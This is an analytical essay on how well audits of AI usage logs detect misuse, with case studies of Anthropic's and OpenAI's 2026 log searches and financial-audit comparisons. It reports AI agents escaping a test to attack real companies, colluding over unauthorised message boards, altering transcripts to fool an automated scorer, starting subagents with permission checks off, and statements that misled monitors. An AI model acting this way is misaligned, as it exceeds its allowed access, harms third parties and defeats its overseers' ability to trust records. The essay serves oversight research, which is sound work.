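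Reviewers might therefore find more violations if the monitor flagged fewer sessions, even if it also missed more violations. Suppose the company raises the threshold so that the monitor flags 1,000 innocent sessions and only 20 of the 50 violations. About 2% of flags would then be real. If reviewers recognised 92% of those, as the players did with items that appeared more than 1% of the time, they would find about 18 violations instead of nine. Log reviewers may not behave like game players, but a company could test this with its own staff before choosing a threshold.

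### From airports and factories to AI logs

The airport results probably apply least well to log review. Screeners look at an image briefly, whereas a log reviewer can reread a conversation, look up the user's job and ask a colleague. If many misses come from hasty answers, reviewers with enough time should make fewer of them. Log reviewers may also get little feedback, which could weaken the low-prevalence effect or even lead them to flag more borderline conversations. But if they were under pressure to clear thousands of flags in a day, their work would be more like baggage screening.

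Extra time doesn't help much if the violation is hard to recognise. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors could barely tell sabotaged research records from honest ones. Their AUROC was 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

GAO's test is closer to AI auditing because it covered a whole system of software, brokers and call-centre staff rather than one person's eyesight. But its investigators acted like ordinary customers and used methods they had thought of in advance. A similar test of an AI audit would measure how well the audit caught the kinds of misuse the testers had imagined. A good score would be weak evidence that the audit would catch an insider using a new method.

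The problem in Gujarat could arise wherever an auditor depends on the audited organisation for future work, including at AI companies. The researchers' method of exposing it is harder to apply to usage logs. Engineers could return to a chimney and measure the smoke again, without relying on the auditor's figures. A second team of log auditors can reread the same sessions and catch the first team's mistakes or dishonesty, but both teams will miss anything that was not logged.

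AI logs have one clear advantage over the air monitors. If a system records every session, auditors can choose which sessions to read after the misuse has occurred, so users cannot time it around a monitoring schedule. They may still be able to use a tool that keeps no transcripts.

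## AI companies' searches of their own logs

A company that stores every session can search its logs after it learns that a control has failed. Anthropic did this twice in 2026, once to look for contractors who might have sought help with biological weapons and once to look for tests in which its models had broken into real computer systems. It published enough about both searches for readers to estimate roughly how much each result establishes.

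### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic uses classifiers to block conversations that could help someone make a biological weapon. In August 2026, it disclosed that these classifiers had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk with models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted most applicants for this work, and Anthropic says the vendors' checks often could not have stopped the people its safeguards target.

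The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the recording of flags, so reviewers had no list of suspect conversations. But the raw transcripts still existed, and Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check for harmful biological content in every message people had sent in those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Number that staff reportedly read |
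|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

### What the scan could have missed

The model checked everything, so there was no sampling error at that stage, but the result depends on how often the model recognised a harmful conversation. The Next Web's account gives no figure for this and doesn't mention a sample of conversations the model didn't flag. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's long commentary in *Anthropic Risk Report* also omits both.

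Suppose a reader thought there was a 10% chance that the log contained one seriously harmful conversation, and otherwise none. If the model had a 90% chance of flagging it and staff had an 80% chance of then recognising it, the detection probability would be 72%, and a clean result should lower the reader's estimate to about 3%. If the model's chance was only 30%, which is also consistent with the published result, the detection probability would be 24%, and the estimate should fall only to almost 8%.

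Finding no misuse in a sample of unflagged exchanges would again be weak evidence about rare misuse. If staff read 3,000 random unflagged exchanges and found nothing harmful, up to about 133,000 harmful ones could still have gone unflagged. To lower that limit to 100, staff would have to read about four million. Testing the model on known harmful conversations would take much less work. If it flagged all 60 in a varied test set, the company could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of conversations like those.

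Anthropic may already have the data for a rough test of how many dangerous requests the model catches. The model flagged 378 transcripts from red-teamers, who were trying to get harmful answers, so it can detect some dangerous requests. If the company also published how many red-teaming transcripts dealt with biological weapons, readers could work out what share of them the model flagged. That share would probably be higher than for real offenders, who have more reason than testers to disguise what they want.

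The way staff handled the flags is a bigger weakness. Even if none of the 30 red-teaming transcripts they read contained misuse, up to 34 of the 378 could have. If a vendor had hired a malicious red-teamer, that person's transcripts would have been among these 378, of which staff read fewer than one in ten. An employee's misuse would have been among the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams, and The Next Web does not mention staff reading any of those. At five minutes each, one person could read all 1,105 remaining transcripts in about 92 hours.

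The result is still good evidence against many contractors openly asking for help with biological weapons, because a capable model checking every message would almost certainly have flagged those requests. It is much weaker evidence against one careful person seeking such help, and it is no evidence about other kinds of misuse, such as cyberattacks, because the model checked only for biological content.

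Anthropic wrote that the discovery of the gap suggests an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us." Its February risk report, published while the filters were still off, rated the risk as "very low" without considering the human feedback platforms. The company has since revised that rating to "low". A reader could therefore reasonably become less worried about these 133 million exchanges but more worried about Anthropic's other systems.

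Outsiders have done little to check the August report. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, reviewed a different part of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that the reviewers worked only from the report and that Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it redacted nothing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can demand an external review of these reports but had not done so when the August report was published.

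### Three incidents, then a fourth

Anthropic's other search began on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By July 24, the company had found three incidents involving six runs.

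In each test, the model had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In four runs, the model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the last, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped once it had evidence that the target was real.

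Nobody had told the models to attack these companies, so the incidents differ from a person's deliberate misuse. But the AI company searched for them as it would search for misuse, by looking through stored transcripts for conduct that broke the rules.

The search missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target. Staff found it in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, in a set from runs that also turned out to have had internet access.

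This miss happened because Anthropic's list of runs was incomplete. The company had reviewed every run on the list rather than a sample, so a larger sample would not have prevented the miss. Anthropic explains that it relied on an AI agent's search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The table shows what would have happened if the company had drawn random samples instead.

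| Transcripts selected | Chance of including at least one of the first six runs | Chance of including the fourth incident |
|---|---|---|
| A random half of the original list | 98% | 0% |
| The whole original list | 100% | 0% |
| A random half of a complete list | 98% | 50% |

Half of a complete list would have given the company a better chance of finding the fourth incident than all of an incomplete one.

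Haste also affected how Anthropic judged the incidents it did find. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had repeatedly stated that they were in a simulation. Its researchers later reran the model behind the malicious package, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through the transcript. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now considers the behaviour misaligned and regrets making strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their statements.

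### Searching 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, along with transcripts from training environments and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

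Human reviewers could not have found the four incidents by sampling. They would have had to read about 167 million randomly chosen transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the seven runs involved. Automated review avoids this problem.

Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check on the search's sensitivity, but four is a small sample. A search that detected only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, so the 95% lower bound on sensitivity is 47%. Even that bound may be too high, because the people who designed the search already knew what the four incidents looked like.

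After two unexpected incidents, a reader might have thought there was a 50% chance that the transcripts contained exactly one more. A search that found nothing should lower that estimate to about 5% if it had a 95% chance of recognising the incident, but only to about 35% if it had a 47% chance.

The initial scan ruled out about 472 million transcripts. Internet attacks usually leave an address somewhere in the transcript, so this was a sensible filter for them, though it would be a poor one for other kinds of harm. Anthropic's summary of the search doesn't mention reading a sample of the unflagged transcripts, which would at least show whether the scan often missed internet access.

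A less obvious risk of having Claude review the rest is that what a model writes in the logs could mislead it. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, they caught the other main incidents but would have missed the one with the malicious package, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled them too. The wider search did find that incident. But if a similar argument misled the search elsewhere, it might miss several incidents for the same reason, and the lower bound of 47% assumes that misses are independent.

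Second-stage reviews can also discard real problems along with false alarms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's monitoring of its internal AI use in an appendix. According to Mowshowitz, the second stage of that monitoring cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also lost most of the true positives. Anthropic also found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use too long.

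The count of four covers only incidents of "similar or worse severity." It leaves out several configuration mistakes that models had exploited, which Anthropic found in a separate check of recent internal evaluations. None of these had led to a break-in outside the test environment. The count also leaves out an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. An estimate of how often models exceed their limits in tests would need to include both.

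The wider search is much stronger evidence than the original one, mainly because it depended less on guessing which transcripts were relevant. METR may be able to strengthen it further, because Anthropic signed an agreement for an initial eight-week independent investigation that gives METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### Why nobody noticed earlier

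Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress from Texas, was more concerned about the delay in detection. Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic on September 2 that the earliest of the three incidents then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that the company started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. He saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

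Casar also complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether these were the only incidents, or which models, dates and types of test the 141,006 runs covered. The second question, about the sampling frame, proved important about a week later, when the public learned of the fourth incident, which had gone undetected for about seven months.

Anthropic largely accepts the criticism. It had been improving its monitoring since the spring, but that work overlooked evaluations, especially those run in other organisations' environments. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It doesn't give the sample size. A 10% sample would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the first six runs, and the automated review would still have had to detect the problem.

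In Anthropic's defence, the two affected organisations it reached had not noticed the break-ins either, and it told the public before its investigation was complete. But once someone looked, it took about a day to find incidents that had been in the logs for months, so the absence of reported incidents before July 23 was mostly evidence of how little anyone had searched.

Anthropic had assured Congress that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the three incidents. Casar wanted the logs, and replied that no outsider could test this claim without the transcripts. The company later published the transcript of the most worrying run. It also reported that the classifiers on one released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents, while those in a mode for autonomous work would have blocked two. The earlier assurance was too simple, because the result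 depended on which product's safeguards were running.

### Misuse that companies do find

Some companies' searches find misuse. Anthropic's threat intelligence team investigates people who use its models for crime, espionage and propaganda. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These ranged from a network of fake dating apps to surveillance systems for identifying dissidents, and the people behind them included suspected state-sponsored groups and commercial spyware vendors.

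*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a biological case in which someone wanted help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, to make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* gives a more alarming summary, saying that researchers had used the models to develop biological weapons. The blocked request is worrying, but seeking help with a grant application falls far short of developing a weapon.

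These cases are strong evidence that misuse occurs in practice. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Before an audit of a large public service, 1% would be much too low an estimate of the chance that any misuse had occurred.

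But the cases don't show how common misuse is. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as notable and novel rather than typical, and the figure of 832 banned accounts comes with no total to compare it to. The number could also rise because the team got better at catching people. It includes only people who were caught, who may be less careful than those who weren't.

To judge whether finding no concerning exchanges among contractors is surprising, readers need to know how often the same scan would flag ordinary customers. Suppose reviewers confirmed one concerning exchange in every 10 million from customers. At the same rate, the 133 million contractor exchanges would contain about 13. Finding none would then suggest either that contractors behave better or that something about their conversations made misuse harder to recognise.

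Routine detection works best when the company already knows what it is looking for. Most of the child safety reports mentioned earlier came from matching files against known abuse material. Only 193 of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic made in the first half of 2026 fell into the category that includes grooming and trafficking, where there is often no known file to match. File matching can't detect a new conversation, though the difference may also partly reflect how common each offence is. An official's misuse of AI against political opponents would be more like the cases with no known file.

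### What brought each case to light

How a case was first discovered helps readers judge the company's routine checks. The checks worked at least once if they found the case, but they had missed it if a tip or an outside event exposed it, however thorough the later search was.

One of Anthropic's cases began in April 2026 with an outside tip about contractors who had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that gives software access to a model. The contractors had used models, including the powerful Mythos Preview, for work outside their assignments and without the filters that block biological content. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but by then the access had been available for several weeks.

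| Case | What first exposed it | How long it had gone unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors' misuse of an API key | A tip from outside | Several weeks |
| First three test incidents | OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident | Up to about three months |
| Fourth test incident | Preparing transcripts for METR | About seven months |
| Operations in the September threat report | Anthropic's threat intelligence team | Varied |
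| Most child safety reports | Automated matching of known material | Not stated |

The Next Web doesn't explain how Anthropic discovered that the contractors' filters were off. In the other cases where a control failed, something outside the company's routine monitoring led it to discover the failure. These cases are few, and they are unrepresentative because companies tend to publish the failures they consider important. Still, they suggest that routine monitoring is better at finding familiar misuse by customers than faults in the monitoring itself.

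The fourth incident is the most encouraging of these examples. Anthropic's staff noticed the missing transcripts without METR's help, because they had to assemble a set for someone else to examine. An outside review can therefore improve an audit before the reviewers read anything, if the company has to account for every record.

Other companies' experience is similar, as far as they have disclosed it. Casar notes that a team at OpenAI had seen its models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody escalated the warning. Microsoft's review of the Israeli military's use of its services found nothing wrong until a newspaper made a more specific allegation. In both cases, the company already had relevant evidence.

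The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's disclosures about its own safeguards. OpenAI narrowed the difference later that month with a full technical report on the Hugging Face incident, but the report dealt with a test rather than with gaps in the monitoring of users. Anthropic has encouraged other developers to look for the same faults. Until they publish how they searched and what they covered, their silence is very weak evidence that they have fewer problems, because a company that has never checked its contractors' conversations would also have nothing to report.

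## Use that was never logged and logs that were altered

Anthropic could find its fourth test incident because the transcripts it had overlooked still existed. But some uses of AI leave no transcript, and some transcripts don't match what happened. Auditors can't solve either problem by reading the log more carefully.

### How much internal use the monitors read

Even logged use may never reach a monitor. Anthropic describes how it monitors its own internal AI use in its August 2026 Risk Report. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), lists the share of each kind of traffic that the monitors read. The last column below is calculated from those shares, assuming that the company samples each violation independently.

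| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads | Violations before a 95% chance of reading at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent software | Output only | All | 1 |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | 59 |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% | 11 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
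| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently | About 15,000 |

The monitor that checks everything in its category covers only the model's outputs, not the user's prompts. That may be enough to catch a model misbehaving, which is the risk this part of Anthropic's report addresses, but it is less useful for catching a person misusing the model. For example, an executive's instruction to look for a whistleblower might appear only in the prompt, while the output looks like an ordinary summary of messages.

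The low rates are hard to interpret without knowing whether the company samples whole sessions or single exchanges. If it samples whole sessions at 0.2%, each session has a 0.2% chance of being selected. If it samples single exchanges at that rate, a session of 500 exchanges has a 63% chance of having at least one selected, but the monitor would typically see only one or two of the 500. A single exchange might reveal an attack on a real company, but it would rarely reveal misuse visible only across a session.

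According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in traffic with the 0.2% rate. If the company had sampled whole runs at that rate, it would have had about a 1% chance of selecting at least one of the six runs in the first three incidents.

Flagged records then go through a second stage, which removes likely false alarms and passes about 50 agent runs a week to researchers. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* argues that outsiders can't judge from the published figures how well such a system works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag invented attacks, but not how often the later filters pass those attacks on to a person. Suppose the monitors read 25% of the relevant records and flag 90% of the violations in them, the filters keep half of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of what remains. A single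 violation would then have a 9% chance of detection, which outsiders couldn't work out from the 90% figure alone. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently, but GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

Anthropic acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable its monitoring, which it describes only in the unredacted report to keep them out of search engines and training data. The redaction is sensible, but it means the public can't tell whether any employee could use these methods or only a few administrators. A METR employee spent three weeks testing the system in February and March and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. METR's embedded assessors may now be able to check the monitoring's coverage directly.

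### The agents nobody was monitoring

The Risk Report describes one case that happened outside the company's monitoring. An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off. The company wasn't monitoring those agents either. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs that people or programs had started on the cluster.

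Staff discovered the agents only because of the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs and deleted other jobs by mistake. But ai.rud.is reports that the company can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

Nothing suggests that the employee meant harm, but the missing record would be just as unhelpful if they had. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) notes that the company's search of 481 million transcripts included logs from subagents, which are agents started by other agents. Such a search can't find subagents that left no log.

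The case also doesn't show how often unlogged agents cause trouble. Staff might not have noticed if the agent had copied sensitive files instead of deleting jobs, so the cases that come to light will tend to be the destructive ones.

Anthropic has since introduced controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks. At the end of August, it said it was also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. In a wider security effort that began in April, it cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, blocked outbound traffic from its clusters by default, and made unexpected activity on its machines easier to see. With these measures, another system is more likely to stop an unlogged agent or record what it does.

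However, the Risk Report, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, says that the monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of the most sensitive clusters. Anthropic extended the monitoring in August but didn't say which employees it still didn't cover. This matters because a few senior people with exemptions would be much more worrying than a few junior staff on old software.

### Use that leaves auditors no transcript

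Anthropic controlled the systems its unlogged agents ran on, but auditors often have no access to the system or arrive after the transcript is gone.

| Kind of use | Why auditors may have no transcript | Where traces may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A customer with a zero data retention agreement | The provider has agreed not to keep prompts and outputs | The customer's own systems and its bills |
| Any service with a short retention period | The provider deletes the text before the audit | Records of who used the service and when |
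| An open-weight model, which anyone can download, on a local computer | The developer never receives the prompts | Logs on that computer |
| An employee's personal account | The employer has no right to the provider's log | The employer's network traffic and the provider's log |
| A classified government system | Neither the developer nor most auditors may have clearance | Records that cleared inspectors can read |

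A strict policy can make some of these gaps worse. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, warns that refusing requests to use AI leads staff to adopt it anyway, with "zero telemetry", meaning the organisation receives no data about the use. The official log might then look cleaner because the riskiest use has moved elsewhere.

People planning serious misuse may also have good alternatives to a monitored service. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, but the blogger at ai.rud.is considers the freely available GLM 5.3 equally capable. If that is right, a clean result from Anthropic's log would be weak evidence that no one had used AI of that strength for an attack.

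Sometimes the record exists but another organisation holds it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs the models acted against real targets on the internet. Most of those actions came from Mythos 5, yet Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts when it published its Risk Report in August.

A company can log 90% of its AI use and still miss most of the misuse. Suppose an audit has a 95% chance of catching a violation that is in the log. If violations are as likely to be logged as other use, the audit has about an 86% chance of catching a single violation, and a reader who started with a 10% probability of misuse should lower it to about 1.6% after a clean result. If 60% of violations are not logged, the chance of catching one falls to 38%, and the reader should lower the probability only to about 6.4%. The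 reader can't tell from the log alone which case is closer to the truth.

### Reasons to keep less, and the move to 30 days

Organisations have good reasons not to keep complete logs. A complete log of what people asked an AI system can contain medical details, legal advice and trade secrets. Thieves would want it, and opponents in a lawsuit might demand it. A manager could also misuse it by searching employees' conversations to find out who spoke to a journalist. European data protection law prohibits organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. A hospital or law firm might therefore insist on zero retention for reasons unrelated to hiding misuse.

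AI companies have security reasons to keep more usage data. According to the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who would prefer it kept none. Its main argument is that someone preparing a cyberattack or a biological weapon may never make a request that looks harmful on its own, so the company needs to compare requests over time. It also wants to catch intruders who take over a customer's account and turn the AI against that customer. Anthropic says it has seen such attacks and detected several only by looking across many requests. The blogger expects some heavily regulated customers to leave over the change.

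Keeping logs for 30 days is enough for a monitor that compares requests as they arrive, but not for a slow audit. If auditors visit once a quarter and the provider has deleted everything older than 30 days, they can read logs from at most about a third of the quarter. The earliest incident Anthropic found in the search it began in July 2026 was about three months old when the search started. Under a strict 30-day limit, that transcript would have been gone, as would most of the 133 million contractor exchanges the company reviewed after eleven months.

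Slow misuse can also outlast the retention period. In the earlier example, a reviewer had to see five of twenty harmless-looking requests together to recognise that someone was identifying a journalist's sources. If the person spreads the requests evenly over 100 days, a 30-day log holds about six at a time. Over 200 days, it holds about three, too few for a reviewer to recognise the pattern from the transcripts alone. A company could reduce this problem by keeping flagged conversations for longer, but only if its monitor flagged the requests individually.

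### Altered transcripts in the Hugging Face attack

Keeping every transcript would not guarantee that they were accurate. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit known software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, because many had received tasks that were impossible to solve honestly.

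*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the outside investigation. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI planned for them to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

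The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had cheated, and at least 20% of those in the dataset were clearly interested in tampering with the record. The investigators found altered entries in at least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All of these alterations were small tests and easy to spot, so the 7% figure doesn't measure how much of the record was false. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents said they wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

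The 7% is probably an underestimate. Wijk and colleagues used an AI classifier to search for alterations, and it missed several that they knew about from other evidence. If it caught only half of the altered transcripts, the true share would be about 15%. The researchers also looked for subtler tampering and found none, but they could not rule it out, because successful tampering might leave no trace in the transcript.

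Wijk and colleagues argue that large-scale concealment was unlikely. The tests they saw were far from tampering that could erase its own traces, and had agents progressed from one to the other, they would have expected to find some intermediate attempts. This argument is reasonable for the period they studied, which ended on July 13, but weaker for the following days, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI did not copy the message records until July 20, after agents had obtained access that could have let them edit or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely to have changed the records much.

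### How far the investigation could see

OpenAI chose the dates and supplied the data, and Wijk and colleagues could not search its systems directly. They first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of that set, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from agents that had used the main message board. The investigators substantially revised their account as a result. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had.

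The three investigators could not read this much in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse the records. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors in its analysis that the investigators took some time to notice, and it sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no evidence that it lied to them, but they were not confident they would have detected a lie.

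The inquiry also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and several researchers gave the investigators a similar account. OpenAI also says that a model first gained administrator access to the software behind the main board on June 26, almost two weeks before the attack began to take shape. A clean report from OpenAI in June might therefore have meant only that nobody had noticed these warning signs or passed them on.

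Hugging Face had its own evidence. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cites public reporting that OpenAI took about a week after the agents' escape to discover that its own testing was responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

### Checking the log against other records

The most useful check on a log is a record of the same events made by a different system. Wijk and colleagues had two such records, the message board and the transcripts. To estimate what the transcripts left out, they drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Because many transcripts had small gaps, they estimated that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of that activity.

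Even if the investigators had traced all 100 sampled messages, by the rule of three, up to 3% of all messages could still have come from agents outside the dataset. The method also can't count activity missing from both records. For example, some agents shared files through outside services, although the investigators' searches suggested that this was a small part of the total.

Companies have other records that could serve the same purpose in an ordinary audit.

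| Record | What it can confirm | What it usually can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | That a computer contacted an AI service, when, and how much data it sent | What the user asked, if the connection was encrypted |
| Billing | How much AI use an account paid for | Why someone used it, or any use on a free account |
| Compute use | That someone ran a model on the company's own chips, and for how long | What the model was doing |
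| Access control | Which account opened a sensitive file or changed a log setting | What the user did with the file afterwards |

If a provider bills a company for a million requests in March but the usage log contains only 990,000, the auditors know that 10,000 requests are missing, but not what was in them. The cause may be innocent, such as a technical fault. Most of the transcripts in the OpenAI investigation had small gaps, partly because the agents' computing environments had been reset.

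Comparing the total requests in the log with the total on the bill won't reveal one deleted session if faults already make the totals differ by hundreds of requests a month. To find it, auditors need to match requests one by one, which requires the logging and billing systems to give each request the same identifying number. Even then, they would miss an altered record if its identifying number and size still matched the bill.

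These records are also poor evidence of purpose. In one of Anthropic's safety experiments, several agents stopped looking for new techniques and only polished old ones, because one of them had become uneasy about the task. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an engineer's commentary, reports that the automated scores looked normal for three days before someone opened the agents' shared notebook and found the explanation. Billing and compute records would probably have looked normal too.

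Transcripts can also mislead about purpose, which is one reason Casar pressed Anthropic for evidence beyond the transcripts. The model that published a malicious software package had written that it was in a simulation, and only records from the real internet could establish that it was not.

The value of a second record depends on who controls it. A chief executive may be able to order changes to both the usage log and the company's network records, but changing both would probably involve more people than changing the usage log alone. The executive would have much less influence over a cloud provider's bills or the logs of an organisation that had been attacked.

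Suppose a log audit has a 95% chance of catching a violation if the logs are unaltered, but there is a 50% chance that the violator has altered them so that the auditors see nothing. The audit then has a 47.5% chance of detecting a violation, and a reader who initially thought a violation was 10% likely should think it about 5.5% likely after a clean result. If an independent record would reveal 80% of such alterations, the chance of detection rises to 87.5%. A clean result from both checks should lower the reader's probability from 10% to about 1.4%, provided that the auditors have explained any gaps they found.

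### What append-only storage guarantees

Append-only storage also protects logs by allowing new entries but not changes or deletions. One common design gives every entry a short fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone edits entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. A person who controls the whole store could recalculate every fingerprint, so the company should regularly send the latest one to someone outside that person's control. Anyone can then check whether the history up to that point has changed.

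Append-only storage protects entries only after the system has written them. If an entry was false from the start, the store will preserve it. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which agents had succeeded in editing a transcript after it was written, so append-only storage would not have prevented the alterations they did find.

An append-only log also doesn't ensure that the system writes an entry at all. Such a log would have stayed intact without any mention of Anthropic's unlogged agents. In a commentary, the engineer suggests having a separate service write a receipt before each task begins, with the task's number and settings, and then checking that every receipt has a matching record of what followed, which would expose missing records. The engineer also recommends that no single switch should turn off both a safeguard and its log, as one did on Anthropic's contractor platforms.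 Receipts would still miss any task that never passed through the service, such as one on an employee's personal account.

Append-only storage also conflicts with the privacy reasons for deleting transcripts. A company can reduce the conflict by deleting the text on schedule but permanently keeping its fingerprint and the date and reason for deletion. Auditors could then tell routine deletions from unexplained ones and check any surviving copy against the fingerprint. They could not recover the conversation, so a clean result for that period would depend on what reviewers or monitors had noticed before the text was deleted.

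## Financial audits that missed fraud

Financial auditors have a much longer record than auditors of AI logs, and it includes some famous failures. Those cases are a poor guide to how often audits fail, because successful audits attract little attention and nobody can write about a fraud that is still hidden. Measuring how much fraud audits miss requires a way to count the frauds that nobody caught.

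### What the fall of Arthur Andersen revealed

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated that number in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* The share of companies whose fraud is exposed equals the share that commit fraud multiplied by the chance that a fraud is exposed. Researchers can observe only the first of these three figures. To estimate the other two, they needed a group of companies under such intense scrutiny that almost every fraud would be exposed.

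The audit firm Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies, including Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001 and destroyed Andersen's reputation. Andersen collapsed, and its other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, also searched those companies for the next scandal.

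Dyck and colleagues compared 353 large companies that Andersen had audited in 2001 with 2,404 that it hadn't. They counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. They divided the rate of exposed fraud at the other companies by the rate at Andersen's former clients. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and extra scrutiny of the former clients exposed every fraud there, the result is the chance that a fraud comes to light in normal times.

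The table shows the calculation for four definitions of fraud or misreporting. The company counts follow from the totals and ratios that Dyck and colleagues published.

| What came to light | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Accounts that the company had to restate | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
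| Securities fraud alleged in class actions | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| Misconduct that led to SEC enforcement | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

New auditors were best placed to expose the kinds of misconduct in the top two rows, so the main estimate is based on those. It implies that about one in three corporate frauds comes to light in normal times (0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45).

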